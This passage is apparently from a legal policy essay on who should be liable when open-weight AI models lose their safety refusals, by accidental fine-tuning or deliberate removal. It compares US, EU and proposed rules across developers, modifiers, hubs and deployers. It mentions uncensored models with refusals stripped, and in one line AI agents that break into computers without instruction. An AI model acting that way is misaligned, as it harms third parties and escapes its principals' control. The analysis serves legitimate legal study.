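None of these rules gives open-source developers a general immunity, but people often assume one. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that they are wrong to. The argument, published in January, has four premises:

1. Free public access to AI models brings significant risks as well as benefits.
2. People tacitly assume that the label "open source" carries immunity, so critics mostly dispute which models deserve the label.
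3. The assumption relies on charitable immunity, a discredited theory, since ordinary tort law doesn't let charities harm people with impunity.
4. Giving code or a model away may be generous and very useful, but that doesn't cancel the usual reasons for requiring care.

Choi concludes that liability shouldn't depend on openness.

The comparison with charities has a long history. American courts began to protect charitable hospitals from negligence claims in the nineteenth century, partly because damages would use up money that donors had given for the sick. In 1942 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected this reasoning in a case about a nurse injured at a hospital, and most states abandoned the immunity over the following decades. A hospital's good intentions do not make a patient's injury any less serious, and the hospital can buy insurance.

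This argument is convincing for large developers. If a charitable hospital is liable for its negligence, Meta and Alibaba probably should be too, since they give models away partly for business reasons.

The argument is weaker for hobbyists. Congress passed a law in 1997 that shields many individual volunteers for charities from ordinary negligence claims, even though the charities themselves had lost their protection. Under older case law, someone who gives away or lends a tool must warn about dangers they know or have reason to know of but generally doesn't have to inspect it, whereas a business often does. The modifier in Chain A didn't know about the lost safeguards, but a court might expect more from the person who made the model than from someone who passed it on.

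*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares free code with donated food and blood. At common law, a donor's charity made no difference to liability, and legislatures later added safe harbours "only up to an extent". Federal law, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. This history supports Choi's rejection of blanket immunity, but it also suggests that lawmakers have good reasons to be a little more lenient with donors.

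The most serious objection to liability is that it might stop hobbyists from publishing. A company with 10,000 subscribers that expects one $100,000 claim can add $10 to each subscription, but a hobbyist with 10,000 free downloads has no price to raise. Most of the models lost would probably be harmless, because careful people tend to worry about lawsuits more than reckless people do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to tort claims, and cites COVID vaccines, rocket launches and above all software. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, has proposed liability shields for open-source AI, with the level of protection depending on the risk.

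But the government has a fund for people injured by COVID vaccines, and launch companies have to carry insurance for injuries to outsiders. These industries got protection together with another source of money for victims, which a hobbyist's immunity lacks. This may not matter much in Chain A, because the firm has paying customers and could cover the cost. In Chain B, compensation depends on whether the app maker has any money.

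Compensation can't undo an injury, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in a law review article on tort law and foundation models, concludes that regulation before any harm is "urgently required". Legislators have made several attempts at such regulation, which treat modified models very differently.

### SB 1047's answer for derivatives

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

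The duty extended to the bill's "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and most fine-tunes. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took over responsibility for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the fine-tune remained a derivative and the original developer kept its duties. chatainews' *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders* (2024) quotes an essay in which Choi welcomed the duty as a step towards judging the people who build AI systems as well as the systems themselves.

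SB 1047's compute threshold for fine-tunes is close to the EU's one-third rule, since 3 × 10^25 is 30% of 10^26. Fine-tuning a model with 400 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/125,000 of SB 1047's threshold. Almost every community fine-tune would be below both thresholds. In the EU, probably nobody has duties for the modification as such, but under SB 1047 the original developer would have had to consider before release what a hobbyist might do to the model.

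That would have closed the gap in Chain B for the largest models, but it would have made developers answerable for what strangers did with their models. This responsibility was limited. The bill required only reasonable care, and the duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled. A developer could have met the standard of care by testing the model with its safeguards removed and, if the result was alarming, filtering the training data or withholding the weights. But the bill didn't require anyone to repair a fine-tune, and it wouldn't have helped the customer in Chain A, because an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about a 140th of the compute needed for coverage.

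### The laws that California and New York passed

After the veto, state legislators moved from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed of the bills then pending. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. Both laws place their main duties on developers of frontier models, again those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both laws define catastrophic risk to include only deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident.

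Neither law makes the original developer responsible for other people's fine-tunes, as SB 1047 would have, and neither lets victims claim damages. California requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, but the hobbyist's small model in Chain B is far below the threshold.

California's AI Transparency Act is less prominent but more relevant to people who modify models. It requires the largest providers of image, video and audio generators to put hidden marks in their output. Under the version passed in 2024, a provider must require licensees to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. A 2025 amendment bars hosting sites from knowingly offering generators that don't add these marks, starting in January 2027.

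The California AI Transparency Act comes close to imposing a duty to preserve a safeguard, with obligations for the developer, the modifier and the hub. It covers only the marking of AI-generated content, not refusals, and it doesn't apply to text. Its revocation rules conflict with open-source licences, which developers normally can't revoke from people who follow their terms. In June, Tucker (2026) reported in *Advocating for fixes to California AI Transparency Act to protect open source* that GitHub had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking legislators to change those rules.

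### The federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

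| Bill | Publishing weights | Modifiers | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developer must publish a report, including its risk assessments | Unclear if the base is a frontier model; otherwise no duty | No duty for hosting |
| MONITOR Act | Would need approval if the model is covered | Depends on who counts as a developer | Depends on who needs approval for a release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government tests first and can block release | Depends on who counts as a developer | Depends on whether a blocking order can reach hosts |

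The FRONTIER Act deals with open weights most directly. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original version on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment, and lists releasing the weights as an example of a substantial modification. A developer that first offered a frontier model online and later published its weights would have to report on the risks again.

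The bill is ambiguous about other modifiers. A frontier model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this means a hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's frontier model starts with a count of more than 10^26 operations, and might have to publish a risk report or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The drafters more likely wanted to stop companies from splitting one training run into several, and a court would probably hesitate to treat a hobbyist as a frontier developer. The regulator would have to define substantial modifications within 180 days, and could resolve the ambiguity then.

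The rules on incidents could also leave developers with stricter licences with more to report. Developers would have to report any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of learning about it. The drafters presumably had theft and sabotage in mind, but if Meta's licence forbids removing safeguards, removing them from a frontier-sized Llama is arguably unauthorised, whereas Apache 2.0 permits the same change.

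The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes emergency orders that would suspend or restrict a frontier developer's own development, deployment or internal use of a model. Such an order could stop a release but not undo one. The July version of the proposal would also have barred new state rules on several aspects of catastrophic risk. It would have left generally applicable law in place, so an injured person could still have sued for negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, which Hashim and colleagues discuss, has no binding federal safety standards.

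Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval before release would suit open weights, because a regulator can't recall them afterwards. It is harder to apply to a hobbyist's fine-tune. If every modified version needed approval, few people could afford to publish one, but if modified versions were exempt, regulators would learn little about a model's uncensored descendants from approving the base model.

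Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, and Jacobs' office calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

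The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision seems aimed at AI agents that break into someone's computer without being instructed to. It fits neither chain well, because the chatbot in Chain A gave a bad answer to its own user, and the user in Chain B intended the harm.

A fourth proposal might affect the chains more. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms. A statutory duty could remove one obstacle to a negligence claim, depending on which firms and harms it covered. The draft bill would also have overridden state AI laws.

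The government's review programme is voluntary and apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the exclusion a mistake and rejects the argument that testing is pointless because people can strip the safeguards. MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail assessment, enforced through hubs such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run models. Critics reply that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users.

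A ban would still make a dangerous model harder to find and would keep most businesses from using it. It would achieve less against the uncensored models already in circulation, since many of them are also on Chinese platforms. MacCarthy accepts that American law is hard to enforce against companies abroad and proposes cooperating with China on narrow, technical risks.

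## Proposals for dividing liability along the chain, compared

Someone injured in Chain A (accidental loss) or Chain B (deliberate removal) would fare very differently depending on which rules applied. The table assumes that both chains start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and pass through Hugging Face.

| Party | Hugging Face's terms | Llama licence | EU AI Act | EU Product Liability Directive | US law |
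|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer, A | No duty to repair fine-tunes | No duty to repair fine-tunes | Duties for the base model only | Probably not liable | May have had to warn modifiers |
| Original developer, B | The same | Can end the hobbyist's licence | The same | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
| Modifier, A | Breaks no rule | Breaks no rule | Almost certainly not a provider | A hobbyist is exempt; a business is liable | Liable if careless |
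| Hobbyist, B | May lose the page | Probably in breach | Probably not a provider | Exempt | Negligence only, and hard to prove |
| Repackager, B | May lose the page | Probably in breach | Not a provider | A hobbyist is exempt; a business can name its supplier | Negligence only; may invoke Section 230 |
| Hub, A and B | Can remove the model but need not | Can act on Meta's complaint | Not the provider | Not liable as an intermediary | Section 230 probably protects it |
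| Firm, A | Downloads at its own risk | Must disclose known dangers | Must disclose that the chatbot is an AI | Liable if the chatbot is defective | Liable if careless, and perhaps for a defective product |
| App maker, B | Downloads at its own risk | Must disclose known dangers | Must disclose that the app uses AI | Liable if the victim can show a defect | May be liable if the app made a difference to the crime |
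| Customer, A | Probably not bound | No relevant duty | No duty in private use | May receive less if careless | May receive less if careless |
| User, B | Probably not bound without an account | Breaches the use policy | No duty in private use | Outside these rules | Liable for the harm |

None of these rules requires anyone to restore a text model's safeguards. Hugging Face can take down either model under its terms, but it probably doesn't have to pay the victim in any jurisdiction.

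The regimes differ most in how they treat the person who modifies a model. A hobbyist who gives a model away is outside the EU's product liability rules and perhaps outside the AI Act, but giving it away is no defence to a negligence claim in an American court. Only the licence explicitly distinguishes accidental loss of safeguards from deliberate removal, and a person harmed by the model can't enforce it.

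The firm in Chain A is most likely to pay, which may be sensible but was not planned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among the layers of a modern AI system. Legal scholars and campaigners have proposed several ways to do so.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study accident law often argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes this principle from Steven Shavell's work and warns that if several parties could each reduce the harm, a rule that exempts one of them gives that party too little reason to do so.

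Suppose 40 firms use the coding model in Chain A and a safety test costs $500. If every firm runs the test, they spend $20,000 to learn the same thing. The modifier could learn it for $500 and correct the file for everyone. The original developer could make all these tests cheaper by publishing a standard one, but it can't test a fine-tune that doesn't exist yet.

The modifier can prevent harm most cheaply, but earns nothing from the downloads and may have no money to compensate anyone. The firms that deploy the model have customers and can pay. Making these firms liable could still prevent harm if it led them to choose tested models or share the cost of testing.

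In Chain B, the hobbyist could have chosen not to publish the model, at no expense. But this might not have prevented much, because the user could have downloaded another uncensored model.

A good proposal therefore has to find the cheapest way to prevent harm and ensure that the victim can identify the liable party and collect damages from it. It should also distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate removal of safeguards, without driving away researchers and small developers.

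### Adding a review of consequences to the compute test

Hacker and Holweg would keep the European Commission's one-third compute rule but add a review of how the modification could affect people. Either test could make the modifier a provider. They reject a test based on compute alone because a tiny amount of training can undo safeguards. They also considered treating every fine-tune as a substantial modification until thorough testing showed otherwise, but thought this would overburden small modifiers.

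Their other main premise is that EU law should have a single concept of substantial modification. Whoever becomes a provider under the AI Act would then also count as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, if the directive's other conditions are met.

In Chain B, the hobbyist would become a provider despite using very little compute. But the existing duties for an ordinary model mostly concern documentation and copyright, and the directive would still exempt a non-commercial release. Hacker and Holweg would partly fill this gap with an intermediate duty to assess the risks before release, in proportion to the change, though the hobbyist presumably knows the main risk already.

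Their review could easily miss the problem in Chain A. They write that fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns, and a set of programming examples looks just as harmless. They warn that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, but a modifier who reviewed only the data would probably see no reason to test the model.

Joint testing, another part of their proposal, would work better. The original developer tests the base model, the modifier repeats the tests on the new version, and they compare the results. The modifier is responsible if only the new version gives a harmful answer, and the original developer is responsible if the base model already gave it. If the modification made an existing fault worse, each may be liable for the full amount.

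Real results will often fall into this last category, because even safety-trained base models comply with some harmful requests. If the base model answers the customer's question in 3 out of 100 attempts and the coding model in 30, one could attribute a tenth of the risk to the developer and the rest to the modifier. If the rates were 20 and 23, the judges in the NICT audit might not have agreed that the model had become worse.

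Hacker and Holweg also propose a voluntary repository of original models, so that courts can compare a modified model with its original years later. A new law could let courts presume that the fault was in the base model if its developer hadn't deposited it. Open-weight models are easy to preserve, since anyone can keep a copy. A second voluntary register would cover modified models, though the hobbyist in Chain B has little reason to sign up.

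Small firms would follow a shorter procedure, consisting of the review of consequences, codes of conduct and template documents, but their liability would stay the same. This seems to work badly in Chain A, because the shorter procedure omits the comparative testing that would have found the fault.

### Treating fine-tuning as its own basis of liability

In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that fine-tuning changes a model's behavioural limits, its risks and the settings it suits, so liability rules are wrong to treat it as just another use of a model, as they usually do. Zhang calls this change "capability reconfiguration" and concludes that people who fine-tune models should be liable for what they control.

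The proposal has five elements:

- control as the basis for assigning liability;
- a duty of care that lasts for the whole life of the fine-tune;
- separate liability for the training data;
- an objective standard for which new capabilities the modifier should have foreseen; and
- duties to disclose risks and keep records.

An objective standard would suit Chain A better than a review of the training data, because the modifier couldn't rely on ignorance if a reasonable modifier would know that training on harmless data can weaken refusals. But the standard is about expanded capabilities, so a court would have to accept that answering previously refused questions counts as an expanded capability.

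A lifelong duty of care could also require the modifier to repair or withdraw the coding model after a credible complaint. Little in existing law comes as close to a duty to restore safeguards.

Zhang also identifies four kinds of risk from fine-tuning: biases that build on each other, capabilities that spill over into other areas, models deployed in unsuitable settings, and liability too fragmented to enforce. Chain A arguably involves the last two, since the firm deployed a coding model to ordinary customers and several parties can blame each other.

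The proposal's weakness is that it puts most of the burden on modifiers. Most makers of uncensored models have published only one. Many of them would probably ignore a duty to keep records, and the victim would still have to find them. The five elements also don't distinguish accidental loss of safeguards from deliberate removal, although a court would presumably judge deliberate removal more harshly.

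### Regulating modifiers, or developers on their behalf

Williams and colleagues focus more on preventing harm than on compensating for it. They assume that governments will regulate the developers of powerful models and ask how to stop modifiers from undermining those rules. They would start with voluntary guidance, then include modification risks in any rules for original developers, and regulate modifiers directly only if serious harm continues. They acknowledge that verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", possibly because the causal link is hard to prove.

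Regulating original developers keeps the number of regulated companies small. But many possible duties, such as monitoring fine-tuning, vetting customers or revoking access, are impractical once anyone can download the weights. This leaves developers of open models with few duties beyond testing and warnings.

If direct regulation became necessary, Williams and colleagues would use three questions to decide which modifiers to regulate:

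1. Do the rules cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier significantly change the safeguards, either on purpose or knowingly? If so, the modifier has duties.
3. If not, did the modifier have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk?

Modifiers with duties would register and then have to show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. Williams and colleagues list additional safeguards, such as new safety training, as a possible obligation where a modifier has altered the original ones. This is the most explicit duty to restore safeguards in any of the proposals.

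The second question separates the two chains clearly. The hobbyist in Chain B removed the safeguards on purpose, while the modifier in Chain A didn't know they had changed. But the first question would probably exclude both chains, because governments are unlikely to regulate an ordinary 8-billion-parameter base model in this way.

For larger models, basing liability on what modifiers know could discourage them from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly worries that leading developers may avoid investigating or disclosing risks for fear of being sued. A warning from the original developer could partly solve this by giving the modifier reason to suspect a risk under the third question. Requiring everyone to run a short test would solve more of it but also bring thousands of hobbyists under regulation.

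### Layers of intent and shared clean-up costs

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) starts from the premise that people set the goal of every machine-learning system before it learns anything. Other people then choose the training data, the product and the requests. Hilbert divides these choices into five layers: the goal, training, deployment, use, and the care people take after deployment. A court would ask whose choice mattered at each layer, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility to assign to it.

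More specific intentions bring more responsibility. In Hilbert's comparison, someone who makes a die that always lands on the same side has chosen the result. The maker of a fair die has chosen only the range of possible results, but may still be responsible for a bad one that is rare but foreseeable.

This approach distinguishes the chains well. The modifier in Chain A wanted a better coding model and was at most careless. The hobbyist in Chain B wanted a model that would answer harmful requests, though not this particular request. The user wanted the harm and deserves the largest share of the liability.

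It is less clear where people who modify models belong in the five layers. Changing a model's weights looks like training, which Hilbert assigns to the AI developer. Yet Hilbert also argues that removing safeguards from a model accessed through a company's online service should shift liability from the developer to deployers and users. The hobbyist in Chain B publishes the weights and may never deploy the model. Hubs and repackagers have no obvious place in the layers either.

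For harms with many contributors, Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the 1980 US law on hazardous waste cleanup. Each contributor would be liable for a share unless it could show otherwise. This would help the victim in Chain B, who would struggle to prove how much the hobbyist, the repackager and the app maker each contributed.

Superfund can be harsher than this suggests, because a company may have to pay the entire bill if there is no reasonable way to divide the harm. In Chain B, that company would probably be the original developer. But in *Burlington Northern* (2009), a case Hilbert cites, the US Supreme Court found that Shell wasn't liable for chemicals it had sold knowing that some would spill on delivery. It also held two railway companies that owned part of the polluted land liable for only 9% of the costs. A developer that knows some people will remove its safeguards, but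 doesn't want them to, could argue that it is in a similar position to Shell.

Polluted land stays in one place, so the government can clean it up and bill those responsible, but nobody can restore safeguards in thousands of private copies of a model.

Hilbert's other examples are funds for injuries from vaccines and nuclear accidents, which pay victims even if the responsible party is hard to identify. A similar fund could help in Chain B, but a levy on uncensored models wouldn't raise much. A levy of one cent on each of the 43.1 million downloads Sokhansanj counted would raise $431,000, which could be less than the cost of one serious injury, so large developers or commercial users would have to contribute. A flat levy would also give an individual modifier no reason to be careful.

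### Making everyone in the chain liable

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states. It would treat advanced AI models as products and let a victim claim full damages from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. That party could then seek contributions from the others. The bill would void contracts that shift the developer's liability to another company.

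The original developer could avoid liability only by proving that someone had changed the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably foresee, and that this change caused the harm. Neither routine fine-tuning nor changes the developer should have known the release would make possible would qualify. It is well known in the industry that people remove refusals, so the developer of an open-weight model could rarely use this defence.

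The argument for the bill is that large developers are best placed to prevent harm because they control the design and testing of their models. This is true only before release, so a cautious developer might respond to the bill by no longer publishing weights.

This proposal gives the victim in Chain B the best chance of any of being paid, if the bill covers the model. The bill applies to models that could cause death or serious injury if they operated without meaningful human control, which may exclude the small models in both chains. It defines a developer to include anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a covered model, so a hobbyist who modified a larger model might be liable as a manufacturer alongside the company that trained it.

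### Duties for hubs and hosting companies

The bill also covers distributors that host models as a business, but Hugging Face could still rely on Section 230, because a state law can't override a federal one.

Hacker and Holweg would extend duties like those in the EU's Digital Services Act to AI hosting services, including some moderation, public reporting and ways to flag harmful models. Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* would place lighter duties on distributors, making them responsible for a file's origin and integrity. This would help a victim trace the coding model in Chain A to its modifier, but an authentic file from a known source can still have weak safeguards.

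Williams and colleagues put hubs and companies that run models for others in the same category and leave their regulation to future research. The two deserve separate treatment, because a hub can't see what happens to a file after someone downloads it. A hosting company has paying customers and a business address, and it keeps the model on its own computers, so it can test the model once for all its customers, filter their requests and replace the model overnight.

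If the firm in Chain A had rented the coding model from a hosting company, a duty on that company to test it would have cost little per customer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) supports similar measures, including new safety tests after modification and product liability for those who deploy modified models. In Chain B, the same duty would help only if the app sent requests to a hosting company.

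| Proposal | Does it reach the cheapest prevention? | Can the victim find someone who can pay? | Does it separate accident from intent? | Research and small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker and Holweg | Yes, if the modifier runs the comparison | Only if the modifier or deployer is a business | Partly; removing refusals normally counts as substantial | Shorter procedure, full liability |
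| Zhang | Yes, it targets the modifier | Records help; money may be lacking | Not explicitly | Heavy duties for hobbyists |
| Williams and colleagues: duties on modifiers | Mostly for deliberate removal | A register helps, but pays nobody | Yes, most clearly | Most small models stay outside |
| Williams and colleagues: duties on developers | For general tests and warnings | Developers are easy to find, but pay no compensation | No | Developers may restrict modification |
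| Hilbert | In principle, at every layer | Yes, with a fund or shared liability | Yes, by degree | Depends on warnings and on who finances the fund |
| Future of Life Institute | Before release, but hardly afterwards | Usually, for the models it covers | Not for the original developer | May discourage open releases |
| Duties on hosting companies | Yes, if they run the model | Usually | No | Could raise the price of hosting |

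### What happens when control is split or lost

Most of these proposals use some version of the principle that responsibility should follow control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies it to each layer of an AI system, from the computers to the records of what the system did. Under its proposal, whoever controls the layer that failed would be liable, and a document naming a downstream company as the system's owner would not make that company responsible for layers it can't control.

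Under this principle, the firm in Chain A clearly bears responsibility. It didn't weaken the refusals, but it chose the model, put it in front of customers and could have added a filter or switched it off. Buytaert draws a comparison with bars. A bar doesn't control what customers do after they leave, but in many American states it can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk and later hurts somebody. An app maker who sees a user's dangerous requests and keeps answering them is in a similar position.

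The principle is harder to apply to the modifier and the original developer because both shaped the same weights, which contain no separate "refusal layer" to assign to either.

Control also doesn't guarantee knowledge, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that nobody in the chain has complete information. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the point beyond which companies can't see the "accountability horizon", and it usually lies just past the firms they have contracts with. The firm in Chain A can't see even that far because it downloaded the model from a stranger.

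Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds three criteria to control: who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can prevent it. In Chain A, the criteria point to different parties. The firm controls the chatbot and earns money from it. The original developer has the most expertise and can best foresee that fine-tuning may weaken refusals. The modifier could have prevented the harm most easily. Sharing responsibility is reasonable here, but the criteria don't determine how large each share should be.

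Teichmann also uses control to justify the AI Act's lighter duties for open models. Once the developer gives up control, the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. This reasoning works when a business deploys the model. In Chain B, however, each person controls only their own copy. The hobbyist can delete the original, the repackager can delete the compressed version, and neither can delete the other's. Someone who runs the model on a private laptop has complete control of that copy but may have no money to pay damages.

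One way to keep control as the basis for liability is to ask who had it at the last moment when it mattered. For the hobbyist, that was the moment of publication, and knowing that a release can't be undone is a reason to take more care beforehand. The same argument applies to the original developer, who also published something it couldn't take back. But the developer released a model with safeguards, and the hobbyist removed them. Control alone doesn't account for that difference, so a fair rule also has to consider what each of them did and intended.

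### Models that should stay without safeguards

A duty to restore safeguards would defeat the purpose of some models. Security researchers, police trainers and novelists may need answers that a safety-trained model refuses to give. Hadley's proposal for pre-release testing also requires developers to remove their own safeguards.

Williams and colleagues have the best answer for professional users, which is that a modifier could keep the model in a restricted environment instead of restoring its refusals. They also suggest an exemption where the original developer has shown that the model poses no unacceptable risk even without safeguards. The restricted environment would suit a police college but not a novelist who wants to download a model at home. The exemption might cover the novelist's model.

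Hacker and Holweg would let a modifier publish after a proportionate risk assessment, but someone who removed refusals for security research would probably still count as a provider. Zhang's proposed duties to disclose risks and keep records seem compatible with research, provided the researcher also meets the duty of care. The Future of Life Institute's bill has no general research exemption, so the original developer could remain liable even if a researcher had good reasons for removing the safeguards.

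Hilbert is the most sympathetic to unrestricted models and accepts that weaker safeguards may be intentional. With adequate warnings, responsibility could move from the developer to the people who deploy and use the model. This is fair to a security firm that knows what it is downloading, but it does less for the victim in Chain B, who never saw the warning or agreed to the risk.

Ramakrishnan offers a reason to leave some of these cases to negligence law, which can take account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. A court could treat a security laboratory that keeps an uncensored model on its own computers differently from an app maker who offers the same model to everyone.
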